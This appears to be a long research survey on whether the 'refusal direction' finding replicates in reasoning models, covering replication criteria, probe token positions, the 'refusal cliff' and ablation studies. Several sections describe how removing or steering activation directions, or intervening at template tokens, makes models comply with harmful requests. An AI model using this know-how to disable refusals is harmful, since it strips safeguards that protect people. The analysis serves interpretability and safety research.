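### What makes a study a replication

Psychologists and philosophers of science have long argued about how much of an experiment a replication must keep the same. They traditionally distinguish direct replication, which repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, from conceptual replication, which tests the same idea by different means. Computing a refusal direction in another chat model with the original code would be a direct replication. A conceptual replication could use a new method to find a low-dimensional signal in a reasoning model and test whether refusal depends on it.

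Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim. A result that agrees with the claim must raise confidence in it, and one that disagrees must lower it. If a negative result would only mark a limit to where the claim applies, they call the study a generalizability test. They reject repeating the original procedure as the defining feature, asking whether researchers who repeat an American study in the Philippines must still give the materials in English and, if they may translate them, how much else they may change.

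The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper suggests that refusal in language models depends on one direction, so a reasoning model that refuses in some other way would be evidence against that claim. But they also warned that their result might not hold for untested models, and such a reasoning model would not contradict their narrower claim about the models they tested. Most experiments on reasoning models are therefore replications of the title's claim but generalizability tests of the paper's more cautious conclusion.

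Nosek and Errington still consider staying close to the original method the best interim solution when theory is too immature to predict which details matter. No theory explains why one direction should be enough to control refusal, so their advice would be to change as little as possible. Researchers can't fully follow that advice with a reasoning model, because the original refusal score needs a replacement, and they don't yet have a theory to justify the change.

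Munger, in *Against Replication*, calls the definition a radical move that redefines replication to reconcile the reality of social science with the tradition of natural science. The definition also makes a study's status as a replication depend on what people believed beforehand, so two researchers can disagree about the same experiment. Nosek and Errington accept this and propose that researchers commit in advance to taking every outcome seriously, since otherwise they can call a success a replication and dismiss a failure as a different experiment.

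In *What Is a Replication?* (2020), the philosopher Edouard Machery defines replication in terms of an experiment's components, such as its subjects, treatments, measurements and setting. Experimenters treat some components as random factors, which stand for a larger population, and others as fixed. In a drug trial, the patients stand for patients in general, but the results are meant to apply only to the drug tested. A replication draws a new sample for the random factors to assess whether the original experiment was reliable. Machery concludes that conceptual replication is a confused notion and that the debate over whether it is better than direct replication should end.

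For refusal, the harmful prompts are clearly a random factor, and resampling them matters because Joad and colleagues' results show that the choice of prompts can determine whether ablation seems to work. The models are harder to classify. Testing a reasoning model is an extension if the original 13 models represent only open chat models, but a replication if they represent all language models that refuse. Machery's account makes the question precise, but the answer depends on a population that nobody specified, as Trott's argument would suggest.

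Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion: What Is a Replication?*, object that Machery's account restricts generalization too much and misunderstands how generalization relates to random sampling. This criticism is fair for language models. If generalizing required a random sample, interpretability researchers could never generalize, yet good evidence about why a mechanism forms would justify some predictions about untested models. They also argue that the account differs little from existing ones that define replication by its function, and that it ignores a deeper disagreement about values and how science should distribute its resources. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, defends the distinction between direct and conceptual replication and calls Machery's proposal a misleading "semantic shift".

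Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by reporting what changed. In *Beyond Advocacy* (2026), Liang, Marriott and Purchase describe a direct replication as one that keeps the experiment, the participant population and the analysis identical while collecting new data of the same kind. If models are the participants, a test on a new model class can't meet that description. Their follow-up, *Replication Studies* (2026), replaces the single label with eight dimensions, each of which can be identical, similar or different. For example, a refusal study on a reasoning model might use identical prompts and a similar procedure with a new token position, but have a different participant (the new model) and a different analysis (a new refusal score). If the result differs, readers at least know which changes could be responsible.

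### Criteria of success

People who agree that a study is a replication may still disagree about whether it succeeded. According to *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values*, there is no agreed quantitative definition of success. The most common criterion is probably a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

The choice of criterion can change the verdict a great deal. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated findings from 164 papers and applied 13 measures of success. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, though the samples differ somewhat because not every measure applied to every paper. The highest figure came from pooling each new result with the original one, so the original success counted toward the outcome. The lowest came from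 checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's confidence interval, a test that a replication can also fail by finding a larger effect.

An invented example gives different verdicts under four common criteria. Suppose ablation cuts refusals from 95% to 5% of harmful prompts in a chat model and from 95% to 40% in a reasoning model, with 100 prompts in every run. The drops are 90 and 55 percentage points. If p is the refusal rate before ablation, q the rate after it and n the number of prompts, the standard error of a drop is approximately

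√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

This treats the two runs as independent samples, which is good enough for an illustration. It gives 0.031 for the chat model and 0.054 for the reasoning model. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side.

| Criterion | Condition for success | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign | Refusals fall in both models | They fall by 90 and 55 points | Success |
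| Significance | The drop in the new model is distinguishable from zero | 55 points, interval 44 to 66 | Success |
| Effect size | The two drops are not distinguishably different | They differ by 35 points, interval 23 to 47 | Failure |
| Equivalence | The difference lies within a margin set in advance, here 10 points | The whole interval lies above 10 | Failure |

The significance criterion is very easy to meet here. Even with 20 prompts, a fall from 19 refusals to 8 would have a p-value below 0.001. The relative size of the effect depends on the scale used to measure it. In percentage points, the effect in the reasoning model is 61% of the original. On the odds scale, the effect looks much weaker than that, because ablation divides the odds of refusal by 361 in the chat model but by only 28.5 in the reasoning model.

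Whether the two models count as equivalent depends on the margin. With a 50-point margin they would, although few people would accept that a model that still refuses 40% of its prompts behaves like one that refuses 5%. With a 10-point margin and 20 prompts per run, the test could not settle the question, because the interval for the difference would extend from about 8 to 62 points, on both sides of the margin. Destefanis, Shepperd and Yousefi (2026), in *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering*, recommend reporting such cases as inconclusive. Of the ten software engineering replications they reviewed, only one did so, and four gave no clear basis for their verdict.

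In *How to analyze a replication study* (2026), Lakens, Leach and colleagues argue that a replication should check whether researchers can make the same statement again by the same standard, and whether the size of the effect differs meaningfully. In a later post, *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026), Lakens notes that significance and effect size are the two measures that match the claims scientists usually make. This advice is sensible, and it favours a strict test for refusal. Arditi and colleagues claimed much more than a drop in refusals after ablation. If their claim is that removing one direction nearly ends refusals, a remaining refusal rate of 40% is a failure to replicate, even if the p-value is very small.

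These intervals show how much the result might vary with another draw of prompts for the same two models, not how much it might vary across reasoning models as a class. For a claim about the class, the sample size is the number of reasoning models tested, which in this example is one. Supporting that claim would require tests across several model families.

### Four outcomes behind a failed replication

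Researchers could describe the 40% result as a failure to replicate, but that description covers four quite different situations. Further experiments could separate them.

| Outcome | What further experiments would find | Consequence for the original finding |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure was a bad port | After a correction, the same search finds a direction that leaves 5% refusals | It holds in the new model |
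| The effect is weaker | A correct and thorough search finds nothing better than 40%, while comparable control directions leave about 95% | One direction matters but is not enough |
| The mechanism is elsewhere | A direction from a place outside the original search leaves 5% | Its function carries over, but not its position |
| The mechanism is absent | Control directions that remove as much of the activation lower refusals equally | No evidence of a refusal direction remains |

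It is easy to adapt a method incorrectly to a new class of model. Someone who reuses the original refusal score on a reasoning model may be measuring the probability of "I" at a point where the model always writes a thinking marker. The candidate directions then get nearly identical scores, and the selection is close to arbitrary. Running the new code on one of the original chat models would catch programming mistakes but not this error, because the score works well on those models. A better check is whether the score predicts refusals in the reasoning model before any ablation.

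Otto Loewi showed that a frog's vagus nerve releases a chemical that inhibits the heart, but he and others later failed to repeat the result with a procedure that seemed right. According to Nosek and Errington, the original frogs were winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs are much less sensitive to the chemical. Once physiologists understood this, they no longer counted the failed attempts as replications. But a defender of any finding can blame a failed replication on a difference like this. The seasonal explanation deserved belief because it led to a prediction that later experiments supported, and an explanation for a failed ablation should meet the same standard.

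A weaker average effect can come from two different patterns. Ablation might lower the chance of refusal to 40% on every prompt, or it might end refusal completely on about 60% of the prompts and leave the rest unchanged. The second pattern would suggest that the remaining prompts trigger a separate mechanism. The original experiment can't distinguish these patterns because it always used the most probable next token, which gives only one answer per prompt. Sampling 20 answers to each prompt would show which pattern occurred.

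A mechanism in a different position is easy to confuse with a bad port of the original procedure, because in both cases a different search succeeds. They differ in whether the original procedure, correctly adapted, would have searched the right place. Suppose the working direction appears only at the end of the chain of thought. A researcher who defines the procedure as "search the template tokens after the user's message" has found a mechanism in a new position, while one who defines it as "search the tokens just before the answer" has found that the first attempt was a bad port. The researcher has to choose the definition before seeing the results.

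Absence is the hardest of the four to establish, because a direction may always exist outside the candidates searched. Direct evidence for another mechanism is more convincing than a long list of failed searches. For example, if ablating any single direction leaves refusals intact but ablating four directions together ends them, the model still has a refusal mechanism, and the claim that one dimension is enough is false for that model.

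## Probes and the choice of token position

A search for a refusal direction can fail because it covers the wrong tokens, and the right ones are hard to specify across models. Researchers usually count backwards from the end of the prompt, so that −1 is the last token and −5 is the fifth from the end. Chat templates differ in length and content, so the same number refers to a different token in each model.

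| Model and mode | Template tokens after the request | Token at position −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat | 4 | The last token of the request itself |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 5 | The marker that ends the user's turn |
| Qwen3, thinking on | 5 | The marker that ends the user's turn |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 9 | The line break after the word "assistant" |
| QwQ | 7 | The marker that opens the assistant's turn |

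Turning thinking off in Qwen3 adds four tokens to the end of the prompt without changing the weights, so position −5 is then the token that was last in the prompt with thinking on.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) uses a different token position for each of its two models. It measures how closely activations on questions about hazardous knowledge align with the refusal direction, at position −5 in Llama-3.1-8B and at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B. In Llama, activations on open-ended questions that the model usually refuses had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the direction, against about 0.03 for harmless controls. In Qwen3, the similarities were all close to zero, and the paper treats that result as suggestive only. With one position per model, the results can't show whether the weak signal is a fact about Qwen3, an effect of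 its rare refusals (67 refused questions in this comparison) or a sign that the last token is a poor choice.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template. Both positions can attend to the whole request. They studied the chat models Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

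They first deleted the template tokens after the instruction, so that the model had to continue directly from the user's last word. On harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public benchmark, refusals fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2. The template tokens evidently contribute to refusal, but some of the drop may occur because a prompt with nothing to mark the end of the user's turn is unlike anything in the model's chat training. Llama-3 still refused more than half of the instructions, so it can refuse without the template.

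Next they asked what the activations at each token have in common. At each layer, they averaged the activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and for harmless prompts that it answered, and scored any other activation h by which average it was closer to:

s(h) = cos(h, μ of refused harmful prompts) − cos(h, μ of answered harmless prompts)

The model's mistakes are the useful cases, because in them the harmfulness of the prompt doesn't match whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options" to make money.

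| Prompt | Last instruction token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

The activations group by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second. The original refusal experiment could not separate the two. In Llama-2, the refusal grouping appeared only in the later layers.

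The clean reversal in the table is partly due to the choice of prompts. For the last instruction token, the "answered" harmful prompts included ones that the model answers only when the template is missing, which are easy to find in AdvBench. For the last template token, the researchers needed harmful prompts that the model answers in the normal format, and they had to add another benchmark to find enough. The two columns therefore use partly different prompts. The researchers also scored the same prompts at both positions in Llama-2, and many but not all of the answered harmful prompts still looked harmful at the last instruction token.

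Steering gives stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues computed a difference in means at each position and called the results the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, steering at the best layer produced refusals 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and 100% of the time with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

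To distinguish a harmfulness signal from a refusal signal, the researchers added a question after each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so a harmfulness signal should produce "Certainly" and a refusal signal should produce "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left "No" in place. The comparison is a little weaker because the two directions were added at different tokens. The harmfulness direction was added only at the tokens before the question, but the refusal direction was added at every input token because adding it only at the instruction tokens had almost no effect. Token position therefore matters for the intervention as well as for the measurement.

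They also checked other positions, from two tokens before the end of the instruction to the end of the template. Only the last instruction token grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all three models.

Moving the token position can also change whether refusal appears to have one direction or many. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other risk categories. The corresponding average for refusal directions at the last template token was 0.89. Two teams could therefore disagree about the geometry of refusal in the same model only because they took activations a few tokens apart.

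When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness score at the last instruction token hardly changed. This may be the most important result for replication, because it means a probe at that token would still detect harmful instructions in a model that had largely stopped refusing them. Most reasoning models are made by further training an existing model, so the same thing could happen to them. Finding the harm signal in a reasoning model shows that the signal survived the training, which is a much weaker result than finding that refusal still depends on it.

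All three models were chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers describe their result as an existence proof. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, reached a compatible conclusion with a different method. They hypothesised that aligned models rely too heavily on information from the template region when making safety decisions, and reported this pattern in a range of models. Intervening only in that region, without changing the instructions, made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Common attacks on chat models also disrupted the harmfulness signal at those positions.

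Leong and colleagues also report that the safety mechanism can operate outside the template region, since detaching it from that region while the model generates its response made models more robust. This is encouraging for safety but complicates replication. If the template region matters because of how developers happened to train chat models, we have no reason to expect the same tokens to matter in a model with a different format.

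### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models add a second stretch of fixed tokens, which close the chain of thought. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a probe's output from the start of the prompt to those closing tokens. They tested models trained with reinforcement learning, including QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking, Skywork-OR1 and Phi-4-Reasoning, and distilled models, including three from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series.

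The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activation at the final token after the chain of thought, just before the answer. The refusal examples were AdvBench prompts whose answers contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" in the first 32 tokens. The non-refusal examples were harmless prompts with normal answers from UltraChat, a set of everyday conversations. With 256 examples, the probe's accuracy on held-out examples averaged more than 95%. It was also checked on JailbreakBench. The refusal score at each position is the output of this same probe applied there.

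In models that often comply with harmful requests, the probe's refusal score rose gradually, stayed high through much of the chain of thought and fell sharply at the last few tokens. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff, and it was larger in deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refuse more reliably, showed little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. Yin and colleagues interpret the cliff as a sign that the more compliant models recognise the harm and intend to refuse, but something suppresses the intention just before the answer.

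The low score at the end is expected, because the model is about to comply by then and the probe was trained at that position. The high score before it is surprising, but it is hard to interpret because every refusal example in the training data was harmful and every other example was harmless. The probe may be responding to harm as well as to refusal.

A toy model shows how this could produce a cliff. The first coordinate represents harm, and the second represents the coming outcome, positive for refusal and negative for compliance. The outcome coordinate is small during the chain of thought and grows at the closing tokens. There, refused harmful prompts are at (5, 3) and answered harmless ones are at (0, −3), so the difference in means is (5, 6). The score is the dot product with this direction, and the threshold halfway between the two groups is 12.5.

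| Prompt | During the chain of thought | Score | At the closing tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (5, 1) | 31 | (5, 3) | 43 |
| Harmful, answered | (5, −1) | 19 | (5, −3) | 7 |
| Harmless, answered | (0, −1) | −6 | (0, −3) | −18 |

The score for answered harmful prompts falls from 19 to 7 and crosses the cut. But the outcome coordinate was negative throughout, so the model was never going to refuse them. Zhao and colleagues observed a similar shift in chat models. Harmful prompts that the model answered looked like refused prompts at the last instruction token, but like answered ones at the end of the template, only a few tokens later.

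The training settings are another reason for caution. With 256 examples and a batch size of 256, five passes through the data give only five weight updates, so much of the probe's direction could come from its random starting values. This might not necessarily reduce accuracy at the position where the probe was trained, but it could shift scores at other positions. Repeating the analysis from several random starts would test for this and take little compute.

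Yin and colleagues have causal evidence that the closing tokens matter. They passed each attention head's output through the probe and identified heads that push the score down at the cliff. Removing 3% of heads brought the share of harmful responses below 10%. Training on the 700 safety examples with the largest drop in score also lowered harmful responses on JailbreakBench, from about 32% to 5% in one distilled model and from 31% to 3% in another. But examples with a large drop are harmful prompts that the model answers, and these would be good training examples under either interpretation. Testing for a suppressed intention requires using a probe to compare harmful prompts the model refuses with harmful prompts it answers, separately at each position.

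### Predicting the outcome from the start of thinking

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, come much closer to that test, though only at the beginning of the chain of thought. They studied four models from different families, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They gave each model 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. Four safety classifiers labelled each final answer, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three classifiers labelled it as one.

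The harmful prompts were hard and mostly adversarial, so each model answered a good number of them. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% and GPT-OSS-20B with 26.5%. The original experiment did not have many harmful prompts that the model answered.

The probe was again a logistic regression on the last layer, this time at the first token of the chain of thought. The researchers reduced the activation to its 100 main dimensions and used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the prompts, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth had been tested. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would give 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliances.

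| Model | AUROC, activation | AUROC, text of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

These figures pool harmful and harmless prompts. Ri and colleagues also broke the results down by prompt type, and summarise the probe's AUROC as 0.84 to 0.95 and its balanced accuracy as 76% to 88%. Judging by the models' refusal rates on the main prompt sets, a classifier based only on whether a prompt was harmful would have a balanced accuracy of only about 55% to 65%.

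The text control is weaker than it looks because it uses only the first word of the chain of thought, while the activation at that word can draw on the entire prompt. The word itself predicts little, which is unsurprising if most chains open the same way. The proper comparison is a classifier that uses the prompt text. If it predicted refusals equally well, we would learn little from the probe about the model beyond which prompts it tends to refuse. The random folds also put prompts from the same dataset in both training and test data. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of prompts from one harmless dataset and 3.0% from another, so recognising the dataset would help a probe. Holding out whole datasets would remove that advantage.

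The choice of layer raises a similar problem. The last layer's activation at one token mainly determines the next token, so a probe trained on that layer at the first thinking token could be detecting how the model's opening sentence is about to continue. Arditi and colleagues discarded the last fifth of the layers for this reason, whereas Ri and colleagues read only the last layer. Yin and colleagues also trained their probe on the last layer, though they report scores for earlier layers too.

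Ri and colleagues then trained probes at 20 evenly spaced positions to find where in the prompt the signal appears. Prediction was weak over most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. Some of this is unavoidable, because an activation in the middle of a request can't depend on the text after it. They left the template tokens out of this sweep because these are the same in every prompt. But the activations at those tokens differ between prompts, and the chat-model results make them the obvious place to look.

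They also measured how far apart refused and answered prompts are along the chain of thought, using a Fisher ratio:

J = (distance between the two group averages)² / total variance within the groups

J was high at the first thinking token, low through the middle and high again at the end. Five further models, including Qwen3-32B and two distilled DeepSeek models, showed the same pattern. J falls when the variance rises, so the low values in the middle don't necessarily mean that the model has lost information about its decision. The variance may be higher there because one chain of thought may be at a comma and another at the word "chemical", whereas the first and last tokens are much the same in every chain. If the averages for refused and answered prompts stay 2 apart while the variance grows from 4 to 40, J drops from 1 to 0.1. Training a separate probe at each point and scoring it on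 held-out prompts would show whether the information is still present.

The early signal is consistent with a finding about another kind of decision, whether to call an external tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a linear probe to predict this decision in reasoning models, in some cases before they had written any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. Early prediction still does not show whether the chain of thought affects the outcome; testing that requires changing the chain itself.

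The toy model is consistent with both refusal studies, although their results seem to disagree. One finds a high refusal score in the middle of chains that end in compliance, and the other can predict compliance from the first token. In the toy model, Yin and colleagues' probe would respond mostly to the harm coordinate during the chain of thought, while a probe that compares outcomes among harmful prompts would find the smaller outcome coordinate.

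### Five candidate positions

| Position | What it captures | What it confounds | When it is missing or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last instruction token | Harmfulness of the request, in the chat models tested | Harm with the final word or punctuation mark | Always present, but hard to locate if the template adds text to the user's message |
| End-of-instruction tokens | Coming refusal, in chat models | The request with the thinking mode set by the template | Absent in a base model used without a chat template |
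| First thinking token | Likely outcome, with the whole prompt available | The decision with the chain's opening words | Absent in chat models and with thinking off |
| Mean over the chain of thought | Whatever persists through the reasoning | Refusal with the chain's topic and length | Absent in chat models and with thinking off |
| End-of-think token | State just before the answer | The decision with a written statement of it | Absent in chat models; with Qwen3's thinking off, it closes an empty block |

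The last instruction token is the most portable of the five, since every request has one, but it differs from prompt to prompt. If the harmful prompts in a dataset end without punctuation and the harmless ones end with a full stop, the difference in means will partly reflect the presence of a full stop. Researchers can avoid this by ending all prompts the same way.

End-of-instruction tokens don't have this problem within one model and mode. But in a chat model the answer directly follows these tokens, which is probably why refusal is so easy to read there. A reasoning model thinks first, whether or not it eventually refuses, so a weak refusal signal at these tokens would not be surprising even if refusal still depended on a single direction.

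A study that probes the first thinking token needs to specify whether that means the opening marker or the first word after it. The marker is part of the prompt in QwQ and part of the output in Qwen3. The first word is sampled, so it can differ between runs on the same prompt. GPT-OSS has no thinking markers of this kind and writes its reasoning in a separate channel. Not every model has a clean way to turn thinking off. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret words such as "some", used Qwen3's switch but had to compare low with high reasoning effort in GPT-OSS.

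Averaging activations over the chain of thought avoids choosing a token, but it dilutes brief signals. Suppose a refusal signal of size 10 appears at 20 tokens and is zero elsewhere. The mean is 1 in a chain of 200 tokens and 0.1 in a chain of 2,000. If refused requests get shorter chains, the average will separate them from other requests partly by length. The average also includes tokens after the model has written that it should decline, and a classifier reading the text could identify those refusals just as well.

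The end-of-think token is the closest counterpart to the last template token of a chat model, because the answer follows directly. It also has the most text before it. When the chain of thought ends with a plan to refuse, a probe can succeed by detecting that plan, and its success is little evidence about what produced the plan. Some chains never close on their own. Ri and colleagues capped thinking at 16,384 tokens and had to close up to 0.88% of the chains themselves. This share is small enough to ignore in their data, but a tighter limit could leave many prompts with an artificial end-of-think token.

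Copying a position index from a chat model keeps none of these roles fixed. The index was a result of the original experiment's search, so a faithful replication repeats the search instead of reusing the index. For a reasoning model, the search should cover the tokens between the request and the chain of thought and those between the chain of thought and the answer, since the original template tokens filled both roles.

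### What a position sweep must report

Searching more combinations of layer and token position raises the best accuracy expected by chance. With 100 test prompts, half of them refused, a useless probe has an expected accuracy of 50% and a standard error of 5 percentage points. The original search on Llama-3 8B covered 160 combinations. If 160 useless probes were independent, the best would reach about 63%. A sweep over 32 layers and 105 positions has 3,360 combinations, and the best would reach about 68%. Neighbouring layers and tokens are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but the accuracy of the best position is still biased upwards unless it is measured on prompts that were not used to select it.

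A sweep that others can interpret should therefore include:

- the exact template and thinking mode, with each position described by its role as well as its index;
- results for every layer and position tested, including the failures;
- the number of refused and answered prompts among both the harmful and the harmless ones, since a probe can't separate harm from refusal if two of these four groups are empty;
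- whether each position had its own probe or one probe served for all of them;
- how chains of different lengths were aligned, and how many chains reached each position;
- accuracy on a dataset absent from training, next to a classifier that reads only the text available at that point.

How a study aligns token positions across chains of thought can change its results considerably. Yin and colleagues and Ri and colleagues both rescale every chain to the same length, so the halfway point is token 100 in one chain and token 4,000 in another. *Entertain, then Cancel* instead cuts each chain after a fixed number of tokens, from 0 to 2,048, and then asks for an answer. The cut at 0 tokens also serves as a check, since Qwen3-8B interpreted "some" in the tested way 35.8% of the time there, close to the 38.8% it gave with thinking switched off. A probe sweep could include a similar check by confirming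 that scores with thinking on and off are identical at positions before the two modes diverge.

Even a complete sweep shows only where information is available. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found that, in three model architectures, safety information remained present while the model selected an action. The variables that strongly controlled the model's explicit safety judgments only weakly controlled which action it preferred. The position with the most accurate probe is therefore a sensible first candidate for extracting a refusal direction, but ablation may work best at another position.

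## Ablation and steering repeated on new model classes

Researchers have repeated the 2024 ablation and steering experiments on reasoning models, mixture-of-experts models, diffusion models and tool-using agents. Removing a direction lowered refusal in most of these tests. The rest of the original finding has much less support, mainly because few of the studies tested it.

The most thorough work on reasoning models shares an author with the original experiment. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found a working direction in one model. A later version, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, covers four models and draws weaker conclusions.

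### Why the original selection rule fails

The original refusal score measures how likely a model is to open with a refusal, but a reasoning model opens with its chain of thought. Every opening sentence that Yamaguchi and colleagues print for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B begins with "Okay" or "Alright", whether the model later refuses or complies.

Suppose the refusal openings have a total probability of 0.0001 on every prompt, so the refusal score is about −9.2 everywhere. Ablation can't meaningfully lower the score, so the ranking of candidates is mostly noise. The rule also requires that adding a direction raise the average score above 0 on harmless prompts. Few directions will do this if the model always begins with "Okay", so the rule may reject every candidate, including good ones. The check for side effects compares the probabilities of the next token before and after ablation. These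 barely change when that token is nearly certain, so a direction that garbles the reasoning a thousand tokens later can pass.

Someone who runs the original code unchanged might therefore find no direction and conclude that the model has none. One remedy is to generate complete outputs and judge the answers, but this takes much more compute. Scoring 160 candidates on 32 prompts takes 5,120 tokens at one token per prompt, and about 10 million at 2,000 tokens per output. Researchers have responded by searching fewer candidates or changing the model's output format, and both choices affect what their results mean.

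### A "caution" direction in one distilled model

The July 2025 version covers only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran it on harmful prompts from AdvBench and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a judge that gives 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. They kept 81 responses that scored below 0.10 or above 0.85 and compared the two groups. Since both groups respond to harmful prompts, the difference between them is less likely to represent harm than the original difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

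The groups' activations separated well when averaged over the first 150 thinking tokens, but poorly at the last three template tokens. The researchers took the difference between the groups' means over those thinking tokens, at the layer where plots showed the clearest separation. Passages about legal and ethical concerns aligned most with the resulting direction, so the researchers called it the "caution" direction.

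Ablating this direction raised the mean score on 116 prompts from 0.01 to 0.71, or to 0.78 with a direction computed from a slightly larger dataset. The 0.01 baseline is too low because the researchers chose these prompts for their low scores on a single response. When they sampled five responses per prompt from the unmodified model, the mean was 0.14, still far below 0.71.

For the opposite test, they added the direction while running the model on harmful prompts it had previously answered, and the mean StrongREJECT score fell from 0.93 to 0.24. This is weaker evidence than the original test, in which models refused harmless requests. The prompts also came from the data used to find the direction, and StrongREJECT treats an answer with no relevant content as a refusal, so garbled text would lower the score too.

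Ablating the direction only at the thinking tokens gave a score of 0.69, nearly as high as ablating it everywhere (0.78), so most of the effect passes through the chain of thought. The effect could come from the changed words or from the altered activations at the thinking tokens, which the answer tokens can attend to. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that activations and text jointly encode refusal in reasoning models.

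A direction from the template tokens had almost no effect (0.06), and the researchers took this to confirm that the model mostly decides within its chain of thought. That inference is weak, partly because they tried the template direction at only one layer, which they had picked for the thinking tokens. More importantly, ablation removes a direction at every token, wherever the researchers measured it, so the best place to measure a direction need not be where the model decides.

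### Four reasoning models

The later version fixes several of these weaknesses, but it drops the addition test.

| | July 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One distilled model | Three distilled models and GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning |
| Outputs behind each label | 1 | 5 per chain of thought, up to 25 per prompt |
| Choice of layer | Separation in plots | Effect of ablation, with a search for each extraction position |
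| Test prompts | 116 that the model refused in one sample | 24 that all four models always refuse, and a wider set of 487 |
| Capability check | Reading some of the outputs | Three benchmarks |
| Addition test | On harmful prompts | None reported |

Yamaguchi and colleagues began with 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. They sampled five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, and also used these samples to study how the chain affects refusal. They drew the contrast sets from three quarters of the prompts. For the end-of-prompt direction, they counted a prompt as refused if at least 80% of its outputs scored below 0.2, and as answered if at least 80% scored above 0.8. For the chain-of-thought direction, all five answers to a chain had to fall on the same side. They then averaged activations over all the template tokens after the request for the first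 direction, and over the entire chain for the second.

They chose a layer by ablating each layer's direction on a few held-out prompts, rather than by using the first-token score. They took the layer with the highest StrongREJECT scores, provided that most outputs stayed coherent and complete. The test prompts come from the same held-out set, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

The table gives the mean score after ablation on the 24 prompts (higher means more compliance) and the refusal rate on all 487 held-out prompts.

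| Model | Score, chain-of-thought direction | Score, end-of-prompt direction | Refusals, unmodified | Refusals, chain-of-thought direction | Refusals, end-of-prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.888 | 0.294 | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.713 | 0.819 | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.604 | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.519 | 0.562 | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% |

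The chain-of-thought direction is far better in the distilled Llama model. The end-of-prompt direction is better in the other three, but only by 0.04 to 0.11. Outputs for the same prompt tend to be alike, so the safest calculation treats each prompt as one observation, which gives these gaps standard errors of about 0.11 to 0.14. On the 487 prompts, the chain-of-thought direction leaves fewer refusals in every model. The reversal in the three models may therefore be due to chance in a sample of 24 prompts. GPT-OSS-20B is a possible exception, because about 40% of its outputs with the end-of-prompt direction never finished and counted as 0.

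These results also weaken the July claim about template tokens. In the same distilled Llama model, a direction from those tokens now cuts refusals from 38.7% to 10.1%. The new search chose a layer only two away from the one that had failed, so the better contrast sets may explain more of the improvement than the search does. Either way, the earlier failure was at least partly due to poor adaptation of the original method.

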